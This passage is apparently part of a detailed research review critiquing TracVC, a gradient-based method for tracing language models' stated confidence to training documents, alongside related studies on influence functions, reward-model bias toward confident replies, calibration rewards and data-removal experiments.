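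Xia and colleagues suspect that models ground their confidence more in content-related examples if they saw those examples in training. As stated, this can't explain the difference between right and wrong answers, because the method takes all its candidates for both from what the paper lists as training data. A more plausible version is that the corpus contains closer matches for the questions that a model answers correctly.

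The search itself could produce the same pattern. The query includes the model's answer, and a correct answer is more likely to appear in the same documents as the words of the question. When it does, the retrieved documents share more words with the exchange, which tends to raise their gradient cosines whatever confidence the model states. Comparing correct and incorrect answers whose retrieved documents match the query equally well would help separate this effect from a real difference in the model.

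### Stages of post-training

Xia and colleagues calculated the ratio after three stages of post-training (supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning), using only post-training documents. They report that the later stages raised the ratio for OLMo-7B and Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B but not for the two OLMo 2 models. According to Xia's thesis, the ratio fell for the OLMo 2 models.

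The published values cast some doubt on these directions. The chart's scale for OLMo-7B extends to 1.5, but the final model's ratios on post-training data are between 1.15 and 1.29. If the chart and the table use the same scores, preference optimisation lowered the ratios. For OLMo2-7B, the scale starts at about 1.2, while the final model's ratios are between 1.63 and 1.85, which suggests that they rose at some point. The claim that post-training affects models differently may still be right, but it is unclear which models' ratios rose.

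The candidate documents can also change from stage to stage, because the search adds a dataset for each later version of the model. The ratio could therefore change even if the model's parameters did not. To isolate the effect of training, one would have to score the same documents with every version.

Whatever their direction, the changes rarely move a model from one side of 1 to the other. Xia and colleagues infer that pre-training probably determines which side a model is on. But they did not test any model before supervised fine-tuning, so that stage could equally be responsible. Nor can the listed data alone determine the side, because OLMo2-7B and OLMo2-13B share a listed pre-training corpus and a fine-tuning dataset, yet after supervised fine-tuning OLMo2-7B is above 1 and OLMo2-13B is below it.

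## Whether the scores measure influence on the confidence statement

Xia and colleagues conclude that OLMo2-13B's confidence statements depend more on documents about confidence than on documents about the question. The ratio of 0.78 behind this conclusion supports it only if four premises hold:

- The retrieved documents were part of the model's training data.
- Ten documents found by a word search represent each kind of training data.
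- A higher gradient cosine on the input embeddings means a larger influence on the model.
- The score concerns the confidence statement and not some other part of the exchange.

Published experiments cast doubt on the second and third premises, although those experiments tested other scores or tasks. The objections to the first and fourth are mostly inferences from TracVC's formulas and tables. The doubts about the fourth premise are the most serious, because they would remain even if the other three premises were true.

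### Whether the documents were in the training data

Xia and colleagues list Dolma v1.7 as the pre-training corpus of every OLMo model for which they give one. They say in an appendix that the corpus was too large for them to index, so they used the public index by Elazar and colleagues, which covers Dolma v1.7. Their caption describes the listed data as "used for retrieving data examples", so the list may show what they searched rather than what each model was trained on. It also gives the same corpus for two generations of models whose fine-tuning data differ. The Allen Institute publishes its models' training data, so one could measure how much of it overlaps with Dolma v1.7, but the paper gives no figure.

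TracVC's scores can't establish whether a document influenced the model's confidence statement. If a document wasn't used in training, its leave-one-out effect is exactly zero, but its gradient cosine is usually nonzero because one can compute a gradient for any text, including a news article written after the model's release. A high score is therefore no evidence that the model was trained on the document. If the training data contained a near copy, the score could still be informative about that copy.

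This problem is less of a concern for the post-training results, since the paper names specific datasets for each version of a model. On those datasets alone, the ratio is 0.80 for OLMo2-13B and 1.72 for OLMo2-7B, so the difference between the two models does not depend on Dolma. The pre-training ratios and the pre-training documents in the two worked examples do depend on it. To check them, one could look up each retrieved document in the model's actual training mixture and recalculate the ratio from the documents found there. The paper's discussion of limitations mentions the lack of access to commercial models' training data, but not this problem.

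### Whether ten word matches represent each kind of data

Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their word search can miss relevant documents and return irrelevant ones. They also say that they chose ten documents per group heuristically, which may make the estimates vary. They describe the division into two groups as a coarse approximation because one document can carry both kinds of signal.

Another weakness is that the same few confidence-related documents recur across questions, because the confidence prompt never changes. Each takes part in 10 of the 100 comparisons for a question. Suppose content-related documents win 44 of the 100, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Replacing one confidence-related document that won all ten of its comparisons with one that loses all ten would raise the content-related wins to 54 and the ratio to 1.17. In this extreme case, a single web page that recurs across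 thousands of questions determines whether the model's ratio is above or below 1. Most documents would have a smaller effect. Recalculating the ratio with each recurring document left out in turn would show how much it depends on any one of them.

The paper reports no control with randomly chosen documents, so the ratio compares the two groups only with each other. Suppose the content-related documents have an average score of 0.03 and the confidence-related ones 0.05. If random documents average 0.05, the confidence-related documents have no special influence, and the ratio is below 1 only because the content-related scores are unusually low. If random documents average 0.01, both groups score higher than random documents. The published ratios cannot distinguish these cases.

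A useful control would match the random documents for length and word frequency, as Dai and colleagues did in their retraining experiments. It would also take little compute. A document's gradient does not depend on the question, so a fixed random sample would need only one gradient per document for each model.

Two of TracVC's three authors have also published evidence against using a word search as a filter for gradient scores. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned seven base models on five tasks and compared 12 attribution methods on 1,000 random documents for each of the 35 resulting models. In one test, they used scores from one method to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods that use the same source of information, such as two gradient methods. Between BM25 and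 any gradient method, it did not exceed 65%.

Schoenegger and Roth therefore advise anyone who wants a low-compute filter to choose one of the same kind as the more compute-intensive method. TracVC combines two different kinds of method. Schoenegger and Roth's experiments used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged, so they did not test gradients of the embedding table. Random fine-tuning documents may also be harder to rank consistently than documents with a clear connection to the query.

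They also inspected 60 pairs of document lists by hand. The inspection suggests that BM25 often matched documents on repeated instructions and prompt templates, while gradient methods often grouped documents by behaviour. For example, gradient methods placed refusals of unsafe requests near statements about a model's knowledge cutoff date, although the topics were unrelated.

The same difference could affect the search for confidence-related documents. TracVC's confidence prompt is mostly formatting instructions, such as "Give ONLY the probability", so BM25 may favour records with similar instructions. The documents whose gradients most resemble that of a confidence statement might instead be refusals or admissions of ignorance that share few words with the prompt. Schoenegger and Roth did not test this case.

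### What a cosine of embedding gradients can detect

In the example with the biography and the weather report, only shared tokens added to the dot product. The chain rule shows why. Let e_v be the embedding table's row for token v, and let x_i be the copy of a row that the model reads at position i of a text. The gradient for the row is a sum over the positions where the token occurs:

∂ℓ/∂e_v = Σ ∂ℓ/∂x_i, over all positions i where the token is v

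If the token does not occur in the text, the sum has no terms and the gradient is zero. The dot product of two texts' gradients therefore reduces to

Σ (gradient of e_v in text A) · (gradient of e_v in text B), over all tokens v that occur in both texts

*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) gives essentially the same formula for TracIn on word embeddings and notes that the shared tokens include special ones, such as start-of-text markers. The formula does not hold for a model that uses the same embedding table to choose its output. In such a model, every prediction also gives the row of each token v a gradient proportional to v's probability, or to that probability minus 1 if v is the actual next token, so tokens absent from the text also affect the score.

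BM25 also adds up contributions from shared words. TracVC selects candidates by their shared words and then scores them through their shared tokens, so the second step is not an independent check on the first. The weights differ, because a shared word always raises the BM25 score, while a shared token can raise or lower the gradient score depending on how the rest of the model uses it in each text.

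A rough calculation shows how much could depend on overlap alone. Suppose every distinct token has a gradient of length 1 and every shared token adds the same amount s to the dot product. A document with n distinct tokens, m of which also occur in an exchange with k distinct tokens, then has a cosine of

m × s / √(n × k)

With 40 distinct tokens in the exchange, a document of 100 tokens that shares 20 of them scores 0.32s. A document of 400 tokens scores a lower 0.24s, although it shares 30. Real gradients vary in length and direction, so this overlap score is only a baseline. If the ratio calculated from such scores were about 0.78 for OLMo2-13B and 1.42 for OLMo2-7B, the gradients would have added little to the comparison.

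Xia and colleagues argue that the score contains information from the higher layers, because the gradient passes back through all of them. This is correct, but that information affects only the weight of a shared token. If a document expresses great certainty in words that are not shared, those words add nothing to its score.

The formula can leave the last token of the stated number out of the score, because a token's vector affects only the predictions that come after it. If the exchange ends with "0", "." and "8", the model makes no prediction after the "8", so that token's vector gets no gradient there. A document's use of "8" would then add nothing to the score unless the same token also appeared earlier in the exchange. The tokens before the number do get a gradient from the prediction of "8". If the loss also covers an end-of-reply marker, the "8" gets a gradient, but only for its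 role in predicting that marker.

### Which layers work best

The argument for using the embedding layer is that cancellation between training examples distorts its scores less than those from later layers. To test this, Vitel and Chhabra measured cancellation by dividing the total length of the examples' gradients by the size of the resulting change in the parameters, so a value of 1 means no cancellation.

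The embeddings had the lowest average cancellation. In Mistral 7B, for example, they averaged 3.5, while the other layer groups averaged 15.6 to 20.5. But cancellation did not predict how useful a layer was. Its rank correlation with accuracy in the main test ranged from −0.3 to 0.3 across layer groups and models. Vitel and Chhabra also proved that including parameters with high cancellation can improve the separation between a clean training example and a mislabelled one.

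The main test measured how well each layer's scores identify harmful training examples. Vitel and Chhabra added noise to eight language-understanding datasets from the GLUE benchmark and fine-tuned four models on them. They removed the 30% of examples with the lowest influence scores, retrained the models and measured test accuracy, using ten random seeds per configuration. Besides TracIn and the gradient cosine, they tested DataInf, which approximates the correction for curvature. The table gives their win rates from head-to-head comparisons where available.

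| Model | Best result | Result for the embedding layer |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | DataInf on layers 18–23, 0.70 | TracIn, 0.51, better than TracIn on any other layer group |
| Llama 3.2 1B | DataInf on layers 4–7, 0.64, equal to random removal | No configuration beat random removal |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gradient cosine on layers 7–13, DataInf on layers 0–13 | Not among the best configurations |
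| Mistral 7B | DataInf on layers 8–15, 0.71 | A version of TracIn limited to ten tokens came close to TracIn on layers 0–7 |

For larger models, early and middle attention layers generally worked better than embeddings. The gap between the best and worst layers for Mistral was 10 to 15%, but the worst was usually the classification head, not the embeddings. These results weaken the argument for using embeddings alone, but they don't show that embedding scores are useless.

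Finding mislabelled examples also differs considerably from tracing a confidence statement. Mislabelled examples conflict with the rest of the data, and removing 30% of a fine-tuning set is a much larger change than removing one web page. Vitel and Chhabra did not study pre-training documents or stated confidence. The failure on Llama matters more for TracVC than the exact order of the layers, because it shows that a method that works on one model can do no better than chance on another.

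Li and colleagues (2025) reported broader failures of influence methods in language models. According to Vitel and Chhabra's summary, DataInf, LiSSA and a method without a curvature correction all performed poorly at detecting harmful data, tracing outputs to the right class of training examples and identifying backdoors (hidden triggers planted in the training data). Li and colleagues attributed this to errors in the curvature correction, uncertainty about whether training had converged, and a weak relationship between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour.

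TracVC does not correct for curvature, which avoids errors in estimating the correction but introduces error by omitting it. The weak relationship between parameters and behaviour would also affect TracVC. Vitel and Chhabra point out that Li and colleagues used the default settings and averaged over all layers, and argue that choosing layers and combining scores better could improve the results.

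### A test with known training sources

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores by controlling which sentences a model learned from. They chose a grammatical phenomenon or a set of facts and removed the sentences containing it from the training corpus. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered one. When only the first model handled a test item correctly, they treated the removed sentences as the source of that ability and checked whether influence scores ranked those sentences highest.

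The models had the architecture of GPT-2, with up to 356 million parameters. For the main grammatical tests, Sindlinger and colleagues trained them on 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. They scored a sample of five million sentences with three methods:

- GradSim is the gradient cosine without a curvature correction.
- TrackStar uses a correction estimated from the compressed gradients.
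- K-FAC factors the curvature into smaller matrices, like EK-FAC, but does not re-estimate the eigenvalues.

All three scores measured the difference between a sentence's influence on a correct test sentence and its influence on an incorrect counterpart. The table shows precision at 10 (the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the phenomenon) and how much the filtering reduced the model's accuracy.

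| Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy, full and filtered | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", "There are all cars" | 98.1%, 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0%, 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?", "Which ran girls?" | 58.7%, 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself", "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0%, 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

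K-FAC performed best on all four phenomena. Sindlinger and colleagues call GradSim "consistently the weakest", although it clearly beat TrackStar on the questions with "which". BM25 reached 100% on reflexive pronouns such as "himself", where finding the right word is enough. It matched the best influence method on the questions with "which" and did worse on the other two.

Facts were harder to trace. Precision at 10 was at most 35% for the model trained on Common Corpus and 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. One reason is that facts are difficult to remove from a corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentioned both the subject and the answer of a fact, and many sentences that mentioned only one of them, but the share of facts the Wikipedia model got right fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. They then tested attribution only on facts that the full model had learned and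 the filtered model had not (261 for Wikipedia and 52 for Common Corpus).

BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts, partly because of how the comparison was designed. If the correct sentence is "Paris is in France" and the incorrect one is "Paris is in Germany", subtracting their BM25 scores cancels "Paris". The remaining score rewards any mention of France. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked documents by the correct sentence alone, BM25 improved substantially.

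Sindlinger and colleagues also examined the highly ranked sentences that did not contain the target. In the grammar tests, most of these were still linguistically relevant. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to connect "boy" with masculine pronouns. For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both. Between 2 and 13% contained the wording of the relation, such as "capital of", but neither name. TracVC could similarly rank a document highly because it repeats the wording of the confidence prompt, even if the document has no bearing on how confident the model should be.

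Very short texts were another problem. For the Wikipedia model, 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to unit normalisation, which divides each gradient by its norm and so gives a single mention more weight in a short text, but they did not rerun the test without normalisation to confirm it. The overlap formula above predicts the same effect, because the cosine falls as the number of distinct tokens in a document rises. TracVC also normalises its gradients, and it compares whole web pages with short chat records, so the difference in text length could shift its ratio.

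Average scores gave better results than the top ten sentences did. In most combinations of phenomenon, method and amount of training data, sentences with the target scored higher on average than other sentences. This offers some support for TracVC's ratio, which also combines many scores and is not meant for single answers. But there were exceptions for reflexive pronouns with GradSim and K-FAC, and for words like "anymore" with GradSim, the method most similar to TracVC's.

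These findings do not apply directly to TracVC. Sindlinger and colleagues left the embeddings out of their scores, used much smaller models and trained each with only one random seed. Their filters also made errors. When they checked the filter for questions with "which", only 62% of the sentences it flagged had the right structure, and it found only 62% of those that did. For larger models, they cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported a fact were among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30 to 55% of cases.

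### Whether the score concerns the stated number

TracVC's second score leaves out the stated confidence. Removing it barely changes the ratio.

| Model | With the stated number | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 1.17 |

The differences are also small for individual question sets. The largest change in the share of pairs won is about three percentage points. It occurs for OLMo2-13B on TruthfulQA with post-training data, where the ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.70. None of the ratios crosses 1.

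Xia and colleagues conclude that their method is "robust to variations in the model's self-reported confidence". This describes the numbers fairly, but they also allow a less favourable interpretation. The shortened exchange contains the question, the answer and the confidence prompt but no confidence statement, so its loss measures only how well the model predicts that text. If the ratio stays almost the same without the confidence statement, the full score may mostly measure influence on the rest of the exchange.

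Most of that text did not come from the model. If the loss covers every token, a confidence-related document can score highly because it makes the words "Provide the probability that your answer is correct" easier to predict. TracVC found these documents by searching for those words, so they may have helped the model predict a researcher's request for a probability rather than the probability it stated. If the loss covers only the tokens the model wrote, the shortened version measures influence on the answer "Cambridge", which is not a confidence statement either.

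An invented example with two parameters shows how the stated number could have little effect on the score. Suppose the question, answer and prompt together have the gradient (9, 0), and the number has the gradient (0, 1). A biography has the gradient (2, 0), and a forum post by someone who is "90% sure" has (1, 3).

| Gradient cosine with | Biography | Forum post | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
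| The whole exchange, (9, 1) | 0.99 | 0.42 | Biography |
| The exchange without the number, (9, 0) | 1.00 | 0.32 | Biography |
| The number alone, (0, 1) | 0 | 0.95 | Forum post |

Only the forum post has any influence on the number, but the biography scores higher whether or not the number is included, which makes the comparison look robust. In TracVC, the stated confidence is only the last few tokens of an exchange that contains dozens. The gradients of the stated numbers are unpublished, so it is unclear how closely the real scores resemble this example.

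The two versions may also give similar ratios because the same documents influence both how the model processes the prompt and which number it gives. A model trained on many requests for probabilities may process a new request differently and therefore give a different answer. The shortened version cannot confirm this because it contains no number whose probability could change.

The less favourable interpretation also fits Kowal and colleagues' finding that tracing with the ordinary loss favours documents about generic concepts in the traced text. As Sindlinger and colleagues summarize, Kowal and colleagues' *Concept Influence* (2026) recovered the relevant examples more directly by measuring influence on an internal representation of the trait under study. In a TracVC exchange, that trait is how high a number the model gives, while the generic concepts could include the question's subject,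 the question-and-answer format and the topic of probability.

Contrasting two stated confidence values, such as 0.9 and 0.3, would help separate the two interpretations. The question, answer and prompt are the same in both exchanges, so their effects cancel and the score would depend only on whether a document moves the model towards high or low confidence.

One should subtract one exchange's gradient from the other's before dividing by length. The two gradients generally have different lengths, so computing the cosines separately and then subtracting them would leave part of the earlier text's contribution in the result. The test would take little computation, since only the gradients of the exchanges need recomputing and those of the candidate documents stay the same.

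If confidence-related documents have more influence on OLMo2-13B's stated confidence, they should also have larger contrast scores than content-related documents. If the current ratio mostly reflects the rest of the exchange, the advantage of confidence-related documents should shrink, disappear or reverse. This comparison should use the scores' absolute values, because a document that lowers the stated confidence influences it as much as one that raises it. The sign would matter when looking for causes of overconfidence.

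Sindlinger and colleagues found that such contrasts are sometimes essential. For reflexive pronouns and words like "anymore", ranking documents by the difference between two sentences gave much higher precision than ranking by the correct sentence alone. For the other two phenomena and for facts, both rankings gave similar results. Confidence statements might follow either pattern.

A contrast would not solve every problem with TracVC's scores. On an untied embedding table, only tokens that occur in both texts would still contribute to the score, so it would be worth repeating the test with middle layers. A ratio close to 1 would also be hard to interpret, because noise alone produces about as many wins as losses. To tell noise from a real lack of difference, one would first have to show that the contrast can identify documents already known to change the model's stated confidence.

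## Evidence from counting and changing the training data

Influence scores predict how a model would respond to a change in its training data. Researchers have also looked for the origins of stated confidence without using gradients, either by counting how often training text expresses confidence or by changing the training and measuring the confidence the model states afterwards. Changing the training measures an effect on the model. Counting doesn't show what a model learned, but it can cover a whole corpus, including documents that a word search like TracVC's would miss.

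### How often training text expresses confidence

Ulmer and colleagues report that Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) found a very uneven distribution of numbers in The Pile, a large pre-training corpus. They also cite Woodin and colleagues (2024), who found that small numbers and multiples of 5 or 10 were especially common in the British National Corpus.

Ulmer and colleagues compared such counts with what models write. They searched samples of news articles, scientific preprints, Reddit comments and books for percentages and for words such as "probably" and "certainly". They then asked six commercial models questions from many school and university subjects and counted the same expressions in the replies. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of expressions in which the one more common in the corpus is also more common in the replies, minus the share in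 which it is less common.

The models' preferred numbers matched the counts less closely than their preferred words did. τ was between 0.33 and 0.53 for words and between 0.06 and 0.47 for percentages. Ignoring ties, 0.47 means that about 74% of pairs were in the same order in the models' preferences and in the counts, and 0.06 means 53%, barely more than chance. Some of the values for percentages are also less reliable, because 79% of whole-number percentages never occurred in the sample of books.

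This correlation does not show that the counts caused the models' choices. The models may not have trained on these texts, and a correlation would be likely even if they had not, because people favour round numbers in almost every kind of writing and a model trained on other human text would show a similar preference.

Counts also omit context. Suppose a corpus contains "50%" a thousand times, mostly in discounts and election results, and "90%" a hundred times, always in reply to "How sure are you?" A model that had learned this corpus perfectly would answer a confidence prompt with 90%, although 50% is ten times as common. To test whether frequency matters, one would have to train models on corpora that differ only in how often each number occurs.

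The counts for fine-tuning data, based on 10,000 examples per dataset, don't provide a simple explanation for OLMo 2 either. Tülu 3 was the only dataset without a surplus of confident wording, so such a surplus is probably not the main cause of any overconfidence in these models.

### What reward models prefer

A reward model's preferences are easier to test, because one can edit a reply and compare the scores. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project with questions about capital cities. They varied the opening of the reply and scored 183 combinations. They also counted expressions that strengthen or weaken a claim in the preference datasets used to train the reward model.

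| Type of reply | Mean reward | Share of preferred texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's …") | 4.03 | not given | not given |
| Emphatic ("I'm 100% certain it's …") | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's …") | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

The reward model penalized hedging heavily, but it also scored emphatic replies well below plain ones. Using it to train a language model would mainly teach that model to leave out expressions of uncertainty. Omitting them still affects users, because nearly 90% of the participants in a separate experiment by Zhou and colleagues relied on plain answers, about as many as relied on emphatic ones.

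The reward model's penalty for hedging looks much stronger than the preference against hedging in its training data. In the usual formula for preference training, the probability that one reply beats another is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in reward. The gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies would give the plain reply a 99.7% chance of winning. In the datasets, hedged texts were preferred about 9% less often than plain ones. The comparison is rough because texts in the datasets differ in many other ways, while the test replies differed in little besides hedging.

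Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied confidence stated in numbers instead of words. They used RewardBench, a collection of requests that each come with a better and a worse reply. They added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to every reply, along with a prompt that explained the scale. When two copies of a reply differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher score above the other, even if the reply was the worse one of its original pair. When the worse reply had the high score and the better reply had the low one, the reward models rated the worse reply higher much more often than they did without scores.

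One of the models tested, Tülu 2 after preference optimisation, shares its fine-tuning data with OLMo-7B. Leng and colleagues also tested Tülu 2 and a version of Llama 3 before and after preference training. Both models gave a wide range of confidence scores before the training and mostly high scores after it.

This result matters for TracVC because, as Leng and colleagues point out, preference data generally contains neither requests for a confidence score nor replies that give one. A reward model can therefore learn to prefer high scores from examples that never mention confidence, and TracVC's confidence search would be unlikely to find those examples.

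Later work confirms that reward models can exaggerate patterns in their training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, and compared the preferences of models and people. Across reward models and language models used as judges, the model's preference differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with human choices.

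Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated reply was the rejected one, and the models' disagreement with people fell to 32.5%. They did not test hedging or stated confidence scores. Their vague replies made many unspecific claims without expressing doubt, so the reward models' preference for vagueness does not contradict the penalty on hedging.

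### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Leng and colleagues also tested whether a different reward changes what a model states. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes replies and training reinforces those with high rewards. One of their two corrections retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence for good replies and low confidence for bad ones. The other leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its score:

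adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the reply without its confidence score, "average" is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, a good reply with r = 3 gets an adjusted reward of 4.6 when it states a confidence of 0.9, but only 1.8 when it states 0.2. A poor reply with r = −1 earns a higher reward by stating low confidence: it gets −2.6 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.2 at a confidence of 0.2.

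Standard PPO raised the calibration error and made stated confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, although its training prompts never asked for a confidence score. Across questions from six sources, both corrections improved calibration and separation over standard PPO without reducing accuracy. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, for example, retraining the reward model lowered Llama's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. A control run that used confidence prompts with the original reward model was less well calibrated than the corrected runs, so the improvement came from the reward and not just from practice in stating confidence.

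Neither correction checks whether an answer is right. Each teaches the model to be confident about replies that the reward model likes, which helps only as far as the reward model can recognize correct answers. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Xu and colleagues that rewards agreement between confidence and correctness itself. The Brier score suggests a simple form for such a reward:

reward = k − (c − k)²

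where k is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at c = p, where it equals p². The model gains nothing by overstating its confidence, and it still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

This reward also favours separation. Suppose half of a model's answers are right with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. Always stating 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated and earn 0.36 on average, while stating 0.9 and 0.3 where they apply would earn 0.45. Cacioli cites ConfTuner, a 2025 method that fine-tunes models with a similar objective, modelled on the Brier score.

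### Fine-tuning on confidence labels

Cacioli's own experiment shows how much a model's verbalized confidence depends on which confidence labels its training data contains. He had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 trivia questions ten times each and turned the number of correct answers to each question into a confidence label, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. He then fine-tuned the model to give its most frequent answer followed by this label. His preregistered plan was to train only on questions whose most frequent answer was right, so that the model would not learn wrong answers.

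That filter removed 893 questions, including nearly all those labeled 5%. Most of the remaining 1,107 were labeled 95%, and the model learned to state high confidence regardless of the question. On 1,000 new questions, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.554 to 0.509, close to guessing. Under the registered rules, Cacioli had to stop at this point, so the planned study had a negative result.

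He then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and the area under the curve rose to 0.774. Cacioli labels this second experiment exploratory because he designed it after seeing why the first had failed. His paired test gives a gain of 0.168, with a confidence interval (0.132 to 0.203) well above zero, though this gain is smaller than the difference between the two published scores.

As a control, Cacioli shuffled the confidence labels among the questions. The training data kept the same answers and the same number of each confidence value, but the values no longer reflected how reliably the model answered each question. After this training, the model's area under the curve was 0.501. The frequency of confidence values in the training data was therefore not enough to make them informative. The examples also had to pair high and low values with the right questions.

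The improved model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it gave 95% confidence and 22.3% of those it gave 5%, so it was overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. In both groups, stated confidence and accuracy differed by 17 to 18 percentage points. Before training, the gap was roughly 40 points.

The training also changed some of the answers and lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%. This complicates the comparison because some confidence statements now accompanied different answers. Wrong answers in the training data are unlikely to be the main reason for the drop, as accuracy fell just as far (to 49.6%) in the filtered experiment, which excluded them. The study used one model and one random seed.

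The table compares how these changes affect the stated confidence values and how well those values separate right answers from wrong ones. For Cacioli's experiments, the measure of separation is the area under the curve.

| Change to training | Values stated | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO (Leng and colleagues) | Mostly high scores | Worse |
| PPO with corrected rewards, compared with standard PPO | Closer to actual accuracy | Better |
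| Labels from filtered questions (Cacioli) | Near-maximum in 98.4% of answers, up from 97.7% | 0.509, down from 0.554 |
| Labels from all questions | Near-maximum in 49.8% | 0.774 |
| Shuffled labels | Not reported | 0.501 |

These experiments show that post-training can both cause and correct overconfidence, but they don't identify the original sources of a model's confidence. Adding a thousand labelled examples can change behavior that the model first learned from other documents.

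### Deleting and rewriting influential examples

To find the original sources, one can change the examples that an attribution method ranks highest and retrain the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) did this for abstention, which means declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. The study used 64,000 fine-tuning examples from the Tülu 3 mixture for OLMo 2, part of the data that TracVC searched.

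Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC to score every training example for its influence on 300 replies that decline to answer. The 1,600 highest-scoring examples were supposed to encourage abstention, and the 1,600 lowest-scoring ones to discourage it. They deleted each group, doubled its weight, or replaced its replies while keeping the requests. They then retrained from the same base model with the same data order, and made the same changes to randomly chosen examples for comparison.

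Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. These effects were not reliably larger than those of random examples and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Using other weights or numbers of examples did not improve the results. This is a poor result for influence scores, because the formula describes the effect of changing an example's weight.

Replacing the replies worked much better. Luo and colleagues rewrote replies as statements such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer", and the table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model then abstained.

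| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-scoring rewritten | Lowest-scoring rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the selected examples always increased abstention more than rewriting random ones. Some of the extra abstentions were mistakes. For OLMo2-7B, the share of appropriate abstentions fell from 77% to 71% or 68%, depending on the group. Rewriting replies to encourage answering reduced abstention.

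A successful rewrite does not show that the original example caused the behaviour. The lowest-scoring examples had supposedly taught the model to answer when it shouldn't, and rewriting them to teach the reverse often had the largest effect. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the ranking as a guide to where new replies will have a strong effect. The deletion test is more relevant to where a behaviour came from, and in that test the ranking was not reliably better than chance.

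On OLMo2-1B, Luo and colleagues also compared EK-FAC with several other ways of choosing examples to rewrite, including the gradient cosine. Rewriting the examples chosen by EK-FAC had the strongest and most lasting effects, while most of the other methods had effects much closer to those of random selection. TracVC also uses a gradient cosine, but only on the input embeddings, a variant this comparison did not test separately.

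Rosser and Lee found similar problems with deletion in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, such as bold formatting, arguing both sides and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC, with classifiers trained on the model's internal activations and with a language model as judge. They then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model.

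For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word like "feelings", but removing 10% of the data did not make the model use this combination any less. Fine-tuning on programming problems alone also brought out most of the behaviours. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had acquired them before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning only made it act as an assistant more consistently.

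The exception was refusal of harmful requests, which removing examples did reduce. Luo and colleagues found no systematic effect when they deleted examples selected for refusal, but they removed only 2.5% of the data and selected it with EK-FAC. In Rosser and Lee's test, the activation classifiers and the language model judge worked best.

A second test confirmed that removal can work if a behaviour has a concentrated source. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 harmless examples with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which made a model give harmful answers on other topics. Removing 6,000 examples at random reduced harmful answers from 18.7% to 13.9%, and removing 6,000 chosen by EK-FAC reduced them to 12.2%. The language model judge found nearly all the risky examples, and removing the examples it chose eliminated the harmful answers.

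In the study, removing the bold formatting from the training examples did not make the model use less of it, but this result is uncertain. A reader's comment under Rosser and Lee's post describes a quick attempt to repeat the test, in which removing bold from the right data did reduce the model's use of it. The commenter warned that the attempt might contain subtle errors.

### A removal experiment for stated confidence

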